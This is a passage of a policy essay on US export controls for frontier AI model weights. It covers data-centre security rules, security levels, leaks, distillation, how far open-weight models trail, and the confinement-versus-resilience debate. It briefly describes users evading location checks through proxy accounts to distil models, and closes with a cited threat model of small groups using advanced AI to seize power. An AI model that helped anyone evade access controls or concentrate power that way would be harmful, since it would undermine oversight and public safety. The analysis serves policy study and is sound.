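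But a developer mainly considers its own losses. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it against a third country's power grid, most of the damage would fall on other people. A developer left to itself will probably spend less on security than the public would want.

### Companies that might break the rule

An American developer that wanted to export its weights unlawfully would have to use its own engineers and systems that keep logs, in a company with lawyers and auditors. Accidental violations are more likely than deliberate ones. For example, a developer might give a foreign contractor access to a server without checking whether the exemption for permanent employees covered that person. BIS reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, so it can expect to learn about some of these mistakes.

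BIS can get much less evidence when the company is abroad. If the Singaporean firm trained a model in Malaysia on chips it already owned, BIS could have proved a violation of the 2025 rule only by showing how many operations the training took and where the file went afterwards. The evidence for both would be in Malaysia. If the firm rented from an authorised data centre instead, the rule required the operator to open its records to BIS, on site if asked. An operator with a single-country authorisation also had to send BIS a list of its customers twice a year. The rule placed no such requirements on a firm using its own machines.

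BIS could still punish such a firm by cutting off its supply of American chips and software. The November 2026 rule on rented chips relies on the same pressure. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres, foundries and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The pressure works on companies that expect to need American suppliers again.

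A licence requirement will not stop a thief, and fines do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Stealing trade secrets was a crime long before BIS listed weights. The security requirements were the part of the 2025 rule useful against theft.

### What the 2025 rule required of anyone storing weights

BIS applied the security standards attached to the licence exception for weights to authorised data centres as well. These standards take up three paragraphs of the regulations.

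The first of them set baseline security requirements for the facility. It had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also wanted tamper detection, a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and no windows in the server core. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

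Another paragraph required operators to have a programme for spotting insider threats and to vet anyone who could enter the data centre unescorted. They were supposed to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and to look harder at people who had worked for companies based there. This vetting was based on employment history, whereas the order that shut down Anthropic's models in 2026 was based on nationality. A Chinese-born engineer who had only ever worked in Munich could therefore pass the vetting.

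The remaining paragraph, which concerns AI in particular, required operators to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, and to log how people used the model. Operators also had to examine every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, and cap its outgoing data rate at what it needed to function. If someone could still copy out the weights within six months at that rate, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, well-defined API that it had secured against extraction.

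For the two-terabyte model, with six months taken as 182.5 days, the dividing line is

(2 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (182.5 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

or about 127 kilobytes a second. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens a second to one customer, at four bytes a token, sends out 400 bytes a second. At that rate two terabytes would take about 158 years. A service answering a thousand customers at once sends out 400,000 bytes a second and would pass two terabytes in 58 days, so any popular model would need the narrow API. An engineer's ten-gigabit connection to the storage system runs at almost ten thousand times the dividing line.

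The test is sensible because it relies on size, the one physical property that makes weights easier to guard than most secrets. A password or a design idea fits in a short message, but sending two terabytes at a low rate takes a long time, and sending it quickly is likely to be noticed. The limit can't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the rule also covered buildings and staff. The limit was also not meant to stop distillation.

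Nobody ever had to pass these tests, because BIS stopped enforcing the rule eight months before they fell due.

### How secure are weights today?

Most discussion of this question uses a scale from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Their *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in 2024, defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs and level 3 as suited to defending against cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. Level 5 is for an organisation that is a state's priority target.

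Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. She stressed that no company states its level publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, also puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. Both estimates come from outsiders, but they fit what one developer has published about itself.

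Anthropic's February 2026 report says the company designed its protections to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Only company-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold them, and limits on outgoing data make a large transfer slower and easier to spot. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic also described planting fake weights to expose intruders who tried to take them.

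The same report leaves three groups out of scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which makes them the employees best placed to take the weights. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025. Before then, it covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company says that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

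Anthropic's admission matters for export control because Washington worries most about Chinese and Russian state programmes, which the company did not promise to stop. Anthropic may still have some defences against states, and its security may have improved since the report, which came out before Mythos. But CSET has judged that the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party.

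Higher levels of protection are possible in principle. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas research know-how is spread across conversations, documents and people's memories. They therefore expect strict security for weights to disrupt a company's work less than strict security for ideas. But commercial use can make it harder to keep weights on a few servers. Anthropic sells its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so copies of the weights probably sit in several companies' data centres.

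Level 5 is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of a standard for it, covering defences that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers. Researchers who worked on the 2024 RAND report have proposed, in a piece for the think tank IFP, a national effort to reach Level 5, with work on hardware, software, staff and buildings.

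### Thefts and leaks so far

No developer has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying weights leaves the original in place and a state that had a copy would keep quiet about it.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved an insider. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took seven categories of secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023. OffSeq's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing AI Secrets for China Startup* lists designs for Google's AI chips and network cards and the software that runs its clusters, but no model weights. Ding's files would have been far smaller than a frontier model, so a limit on outgoing data might not have caught them. Still,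 he took files for nearly a year from a company with one of the best security teams in the industry.

Two leaks show what can happen when a developer shares weights with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. Neither was a heavily guarded frontier model. But Mistral's customer was in much the same position as the German carmaker that could have received weights without a licence under the 2025 rule, and the leak made the weights available in every country at once.

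### What BIS has to enforce with

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for 2024 and raised that to about $235 million for 2026. In recent years the bureau has had fewer than 600 staff to cover every kind of export it controls, from machine tools to shotguns. About a dozen of its officers work abroad, and one reportedly covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Goodrich told ChinaTalk that BIS had quite limited means of enforcement. He compared checking data centres without a record of where the chips are to looking for a needle in a haystack.

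The penalties are heavy enough to frighten a company. Under ECRA, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for a person, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can bar a company from exporting. The maximum prison term is longer than the maximums for the crimes in the Ding case, which Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports as 10 years per count of trade-secret theft and 15 per count of economic espionage.

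No export case over model weights had become public by early December 2026. The closest precedent is the case against Cadence, an American company that makes software for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. So the government can punish an established company for exporting software, but in that case the punishment came years after the sales, and a frontier model might be out of date before a similar case ended.

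### Why smuggled chips are a mixed guide

The record on chips is discouraging. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little of the smuggling anyone could observe. In December 2025 prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Johnson mentions reports that some chips from $12 billion worth of deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may also have ended up in China.

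Chips are easier to trace than weights because they have serial numbers and take up space, and a smuggler who wants a useful cluster has to move thousands of them. The 2025 rule required authorised operators to account for their chips twice a year. Applicants for a single-country authorisation also had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, and BIS suggested measuring how long the chips took to reply to signals from nearby servers.

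A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply, because a signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply in two milliseconds, the signal took about one millisecond each way, so the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. A reply that fast can't come from Beijing, provided that the chip itself sent it, but a slow reply proves little because network traffic can also cause delay.

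Nothing similar works for weights, because the original file can sit in Virginia and pass every inspection while a copy runs in Beijing. The developer might recognise its model from the answers if the copy's owner sold access to it, but if a ministry used the copy privately, nobody outside could test it.

Weights are easier to control than chips in one respect, because so few organisations hold them. Nvidia's chips go to many buyers and resellers around the world, while perhaps a dozen companies hold the weights of a leading closed model, including the cloud companies that run it for the developer. A government could inspect all of those companies' sites, but not every data centre with smuggled chips.

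A single failure also matters more for weights than for chips. If one chip in ten gets through, the buyer is still short of computing power, but if one copy of a model's weights gets through, the control has failed for that model, because the new owner can make unlimited copies. The new owner still needs chips to run the model, though not many. The example model would fit on 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a few more would provide working space. The November 2026 rule starts to apply at about 750 chips of the kind used in the earlier examples. Serving millions of people would take many more than 25 chips, but an intelligence service using the model to look for software flaws wouldn't need to do that.

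### Checking who uses a model

A control on use is easier to enforce in that every request passes through the developer's computers. If the developer allows a prohibited use by mistake, the user keeps the answers already given but does not get the weights.

A user's location is the easiest thing for a developer to check, but also the easiest for the user to disguise. The developer can look up the country of the internet address a request comes from, but someone in Moscow who connects through a rented server in Frankfurt appears to be in Germany. Checking payment details and phone numbers makes this harder, though a user can get around those checks by going through a reseller or a friend with an account. A ban by location therefore keeps out ordinary customers better than determined ones. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups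 of using proxy accounts to get around developers' checks and distil their models.

A developer can go further and check customers' identities by asking for a passport and a live photograph, as many banks do. This confirms that a real person opened the account, but the developer can't easily confirm who is using it a month later. Identity checks also put off honest customers and require the developer to hold copies of millions of identity documents, which would be a target for thieves.

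Nationality is even harder to check. A passport is not enough, because a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States did not count as a foreign person under the June 2026 letter. The developer would also need immigration papers, and would have to notice if the holder's status changed. Most business customers buy access for a whole company, so the employer would have to check its own staff. Software that sends requests automatically has no nationality. Anthropic could perhaps have built such a system if it had been given weeks of notice instead of 90 minutes.

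Even a perfect nationality check would not show who intends to misuse a model. It would exclude a nurse in Toronto and admit an American whom Russian intelligence had paid to pass on the model's answers. A developer is more likely to find the American if it monitors users' requests and investigates accounts that look for ways to break into other people's networks.

Vetting works best with a short list of institutions, such as the hundred or so that Lutnick cleared for Mythos 5. Officials or the developer can check each one's owners, staff and security, and hold it responsible for its users. But poor control of access at any one of them can let unauthorised users in. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached an early version of Mythos through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor, on the same day the company opened the model to its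 first few partners.

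## How long would confined models stay ahead of what others can get?

Even if no weights leaked, other developers would eventually have models as good as the confined ones. They could do the research themselves, wait for training to become cheaper, or train on the confined models' answers. By most measurements from 2026, anyone could download an equally capable model within about four to eight months of a closed model's release.

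### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day. This test was generous, because it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

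The average gap in score was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months, so the stricter figure is probably more accurate.

Public benchmarks tend to flatter open-weight models, because developers can tune their models to them. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks, including two that it considered uncontaminated by training data. It analysed the results as if the models were students sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

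p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI used all the results to estimate each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ), then converted θ to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's model matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

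Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a gap of four months on cyber tasks and about six months overall. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. To measure the gap between countries, Epoch AI compares the best Chinese and American models since 2023, whether or not their weights are public.

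| What was compared | Gap in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

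News reports have sometimes made the lead look smaller. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its rank in a test of front-end coding. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for which they asked each model to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

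These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the overall gap grew from an average of three months between 2023 and late 2025 to four months. UK AISI's estimate of the cyber gap shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) remarks that American companies have far more resources but cannot seem to pull away.

All these gaps are measured between public releases. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so its real lead may be longer. But a single company's lead is usually shorter than its country's. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, and that no model since has held it for much more than three months. The US government therefore gains less from restricting one company's models, as it did in June, if another American company is about to release something as good.

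### How fast training gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Longterm Wiki gives Epoch's estimate that the efficiency of training methods doubles every 6 to 12 months. This is a second-hand figure with a wide range, but it is good enough to show what happens to a fixed threshold. If efficiency doubles every T months, then after t months a developer can match a model that once took 10^26 operations with

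10^26 × 2^(−t/T)

After two years, matching the original model would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations if T is 12, and about 6 × 10^24 if T is 6. Ten thousand chips that would have needed nearly four months to train the original could match it two years later in one to four weeks. Even 750 such chips, roughly the number at which the November 2026 rule on rented computing begins to apply, could do it in 13 months if T is 12, or about three months if T is 6.

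If the 2025 rule had lasted until its second anniversary in January 2027, a company could by then have used a quarter to a sixteenth of the compute to train a model as capable as the ones BIS set out to control, and exported it freely. BIS would also have had many more models to license, because companies were spending more on training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

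Epoch's figures for individual models suggest an even faster fall in cost:

| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 |

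DeepSeek matched GPT-5 in under nine months with about a seventh of the compute, and Moonshot passed Grok 4 in under seven months with about an eighty-sixth. Better methods may not explain the whole difference in compute. Epoch labels its figures for the two American models "speculative", xAI may have trained Grok 4 inefficiently, and the Chinese companies may have trained their models on American models' answers.

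### Distillation

A rival can distil a model from its answers without having its weights. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents for a story that AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One paper, from November 2024, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and keep using it.

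On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). When the Commerce Department raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026), but the Chinese developers chose to publish those weights.

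People who talked to Reuters disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, because if distillation is the main reason, American officials need not conclude that the chip controls failed, and Chinese developers deserve less credit for their own research.

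The performance of the Chinese models gives some support to both accounts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest exploits, which would make sense if American safeguards had kept Moonshot from collecting good examples of that work. But GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, released within the previous two months. Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training, the stage after pre-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The gains could have come from skilful research or from distillation, since developers who train on another model's answers usually do so in post-training.

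The disagreement matters for policy because a control on weights does not stop distillation. If the American official is right, holding a model back from general use would extend its lead more than guarding its weights would, because other developers could not train on the answers of a model they cannot query. If the other two are right, holding the model back would cut off every foreign customer and slow Chinese developers only a little.

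### Where the 2025 threshold would stand today

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed two models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 has since joined them. Epoch gives no figures for the leading closed models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI probably exceed 10^26, since their predecessors were already near or above it and training budgets have grown. Epoch's projection of ten models by 2026 is a reasonable guess at the total.

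Probably no leading open-weight model reaches the compute threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took a quarter of that. Kimi K3 is the most likely exception because it has more than two trillion parameters. But to reach the threshold, Moonshot would have had to use 17 times as much compute as it did for Kimi K2.5 less than six months earlier.

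BIS's threshold would have risen once a developer needed more than 10^26 operations to match the best open-weight model. DeepSeek's training suggests that about 10^25 is enough to match V4 Pro. Even if matching Kimi K3 takes five times as much, the threshold would still be 10^26. Yet open-weight models have improved a lot since BIS wrote the rule. Epoch scores DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, at about 133 and GLM-5.2 at about 153. The threshold would not have risen with this improvement because BIS tied it to the amount of compute, and open-weight developers improved their models mostly by using compute better.

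If Epoch's estimates are right, the rule would have been too strict in one case and too loose in another. xAI would still need a licence to export the weights of Grok 4, even though anyone can download a better model from China. OpenAI could have sent GPT-5's weights almost anywhere on the day it launched, even though GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4. The conclusion about GPT-5 is less certain than the one about Grok 4. The rule would have covered GPT-5 if OpenAI used just over one and a half times as much compute as Epoch estimates, while Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 would have to be five times too high for that model to fall below the threshold.

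Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed, accounts for part of the problem. BIS counted the computing operations used in this training like any others, but they can improve a particular skill more than the same number of operations used to train on text. Epoch AI finds that progress has been nearly twice as fast since April 2024, around the time that leading developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking without using a larger base model.

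The threshold also left out the computation used to run a model, which is roughly two operations per active parameter for each token processed. UK AISI allows 100 million tokens for each simulated attack. A model with 10^11 active parameters would use about 2 × 10^19 operations to process that many, or a five-millionth of the threshold. Models get further through the attack as they use more tokens, so a user who can wait and spend a modest amount can get more out of a model than its training compute would suggest.

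BIS's provision on small models trained on large ones' answers applied only when those answers accounted for more than ten per cent of the new model's training. The Shanghai project shows how easily a developer could stay below that limit. Even if each of its 10,750 examples ran to 10,000 tokens, training a 72-billion-parameter model on them would take about 5 × 10^19 operations. Alibaba had already used about 8 × 10^24 to train the model, so the distilled answers would account for less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total.

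### Can controls still work?

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests applying pressure on chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and model know-how, all of which come into play before anyone publishes a model. FDD expects controls to raise China's costs and delay it while the United States puts its own AI to use, but not to stop China altogether.

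Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that three years of chip controls failed to produce a lasting gap, and may have pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. These figures are good evidence that the controls have not kept customers from switching to Chinese models, but they reflect price more than capability. Graylin and Rosenwasser's claim that the gap narrowed fits UK AISI's cyber tests better than Epoch's overall measure.

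Supporters and critics of chip controls can both explain a gap that stays at several months. The controls may be holding back rivals who would otherwise have caught up, or they may make little difference because followers can copy a leader's methods after about the same delay either way. Nobody has measured how large the gap would be without the controls.

The case of weights is clearer. No leak of the leading American models' weights has been disclosed, yet their lead is only about four to eight months. A perfectly enforced control on weights could keep a theft or sale from ending that lead early, but could not lengthen it. The Polish software company that BIS would have refused could get a comparable model for free after a few months. This supports Graylin and Rosenwasser's doubts that confinement can last, but is consistent with Khawam's view that a control in the right place can still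 buy time.

### What a few months are worth

A lead of a few months can matter a lot for cyberattacks, because a handful of skilled users can do great damage. UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. While only a closed model can find certain flaws, its developer can give it to the people who maintain the software and keep it from attackers. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers have the same ability. UK AISI put the cost of a simulated attack with GLM-5.2 at only about $46.

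Defenders have to get their repairs to users while the confined models are still ahead. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Large institutions are slow to install fixes. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The June order cut off the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks of the period in which it was ahead.

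The length of the lead depends on how large a jump the closed model made. At the usual lag of six or seven months, open-weight models would match April's Mythos Preview by about November 2026. But Epoch AI judged that model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so open-weight developers may need until the middle of 2027 if they only keep up with the trend. Z.ai's own results support the earlier date. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says the company reported a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the test that Kimi K3 did badly on. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2, though the two may not have run the test in the same way. Uren (2026) concluded in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over confining Mythos moot. That will eventually be true of each model, but it was premature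 in June if defenders could still gain several months.

A short lead is worth much less when the benefit depends on wide adoption. A manufacturer or an army may take years to reorganise its work around AI, and one that starts now with a slightly weaker model may finish ahead of one that waits for the best. Price also matters more when AI is used widely. On tasks that both models solved reliably, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that national success will depend on how widely AI spreads through industry. If so, a government that withholds its best models gives up customers to protect a lead that will end before most of those customers could have benefited from it.

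AI research could be an exception, because a developer can use its best model to build the next one without selling it to anyone. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counts the speed-up from new AI as one factor in the gap. If that speed-up becomes large enough, a six-month lead could grow instead of shrinking, and the gaps measured in 2026 would be a poor guide to how long later models stay ahead.

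## Does confining frontier models reduce danger or concentrate power?

Advocates of confinement worry about what terrorists, criminals and hostile states could do with the best models. Some opponents worry more about what the people who still have the models could do with them. Others expect confinement to fail and leave everyone else unprepared.

### The nuclear analogy

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the case for confinement in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that all states, even rivals, have an interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists, and they borrowed three measures from the control of weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced chips as they track the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. They would keep the weights of the most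 advanced models from rogue actors, as they do with other sensitive information. Developers would also have to build in safeguards against malicious users.

This analogy correctly matches chips to uranium and weights to a secret. A bomb-maker needs a certain quantity of uranium and uses it up, and stealing it leaves a shortfall in the owner's inventory. Inspectors can count uranium and, with more difficulty, chips, but they cannot count copies of model weights.

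Nuclear control also includes a bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to civil nuclear power under international inspection. The 2025 rule offered data-centre operators a similar bargain for chips, but a Polish software company could not have gained access to weights by accepting inspections. The nuclear analogy therefore supports guarding weights well wherever they are, but gives little support to refusing them to most of the world's companies.

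A more modest argument for confinement, and the one behind Project Glasswing, is that it gives defenders time to repair their software. Such a control can be useful even if it eventually fails, but it has to give defenders access to the model, and many of them are foreign.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main case against confinement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build a capable model is already widespread and that the cost is insignificant for a state. As training gets cheaper, they argue, a government would have to watch more and more data centres to keep the policy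 working, and malicious developers would ignore its licences.

They also think nonproliferation creates dangers of its own. If most applications depend on a few models, a flaw in one model exposes every application that uses it, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside the few companies that own the models can study them closely enough to make them safe. And a country that relies on keeping a capability secret may neglect its other defences, so a single leak could do great damage.

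Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the harm when a dangerous capability spreads. A government can guard against biological weapons, for example, by restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether a terrorist learned the method from a chatbot or a library. It can guard against hacking by helping defenders adopt AI.

In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, so restricting them would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. They were less confident in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that AI may upset the balance, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access might help in the short run. But they expect restrictions to gain a few months at most,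 because open-weight models are so close behind.

Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and defenders gained most because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a skilled person usually has to turn a flaw found by a fuzzer into a working attack, while models such as Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3 can do both.

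Resilience has a weakness, which is that somebody has to pay for it and organise it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little, because the work needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive branch can restrict a company on its own. A hospital with outdated software gains nothing from a resilience policy that Congress has not funded. Until Congress provides the money, a delay of a few months may be the only protection available, though it will be wasted if nobody uses it to repair the hospital's systems.

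The two policies also conflict in one respect. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They recommend pursuing both cautiously and being ready to change course. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects their comparison with earlier technologies but says their policy conclusions may still be correct. It argues that because AI is unusual, the West must not slow its own defences while adversaries improve their attacks. It also calls for the United States and its allies to keep control over the technology's direction, so its position would not satisfy a government outside that group.

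### Depending on somebody's permission

Countries outside the approved group objected to the 2025 rule partly because it made them dependent on Washington. In June 2026, Americans became dependent on it too. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, said he had no choice but to write his newsletter without Claude Fable 5 (Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*).

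Outsiders can use open-weight models instead, and according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Chinese laboratories have become the global default for these. For ordinary purposes, confining American models may therefore shift more influence to China than it concentrates in the United States. The danger of concentrated power is greatest for abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

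Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that, before the June order, the White House had already asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos further. Officials apparently feared that its hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The second reason is unrelated to danger. It would apply to any useful model in short supply, and acting on it would leave officials with more access and everyone else with less.

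Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, does not think Anthropic should decide alone either. Without the government's involvement, the company would still have chosen who could use Mythos, and a hospital it turned down would have had no better way to appeal. But a developer that wants revenue has a reason to widen access when it safely can, and unlike a government, it cannot stop competitors from serving the hospital.

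The government can also use its power over exports for other purposes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, said in October that export controls can keep AI laboratories in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He had earlier called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). His October remark shows that a senior official regards export controls as a way to discipline developers as well as to keep technology from foreigners. But Michael does not run export controls, and the remark does not prove why Commerce acted in June.

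The most serious version of this worry is that a small group could use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that would-be dictators have always needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do the work of those people. They warn that a few leaders or executives might gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at strategy, hacking or weapons design. They recommend that several independent institutions share access to the strongest systems, so that each can check the others.

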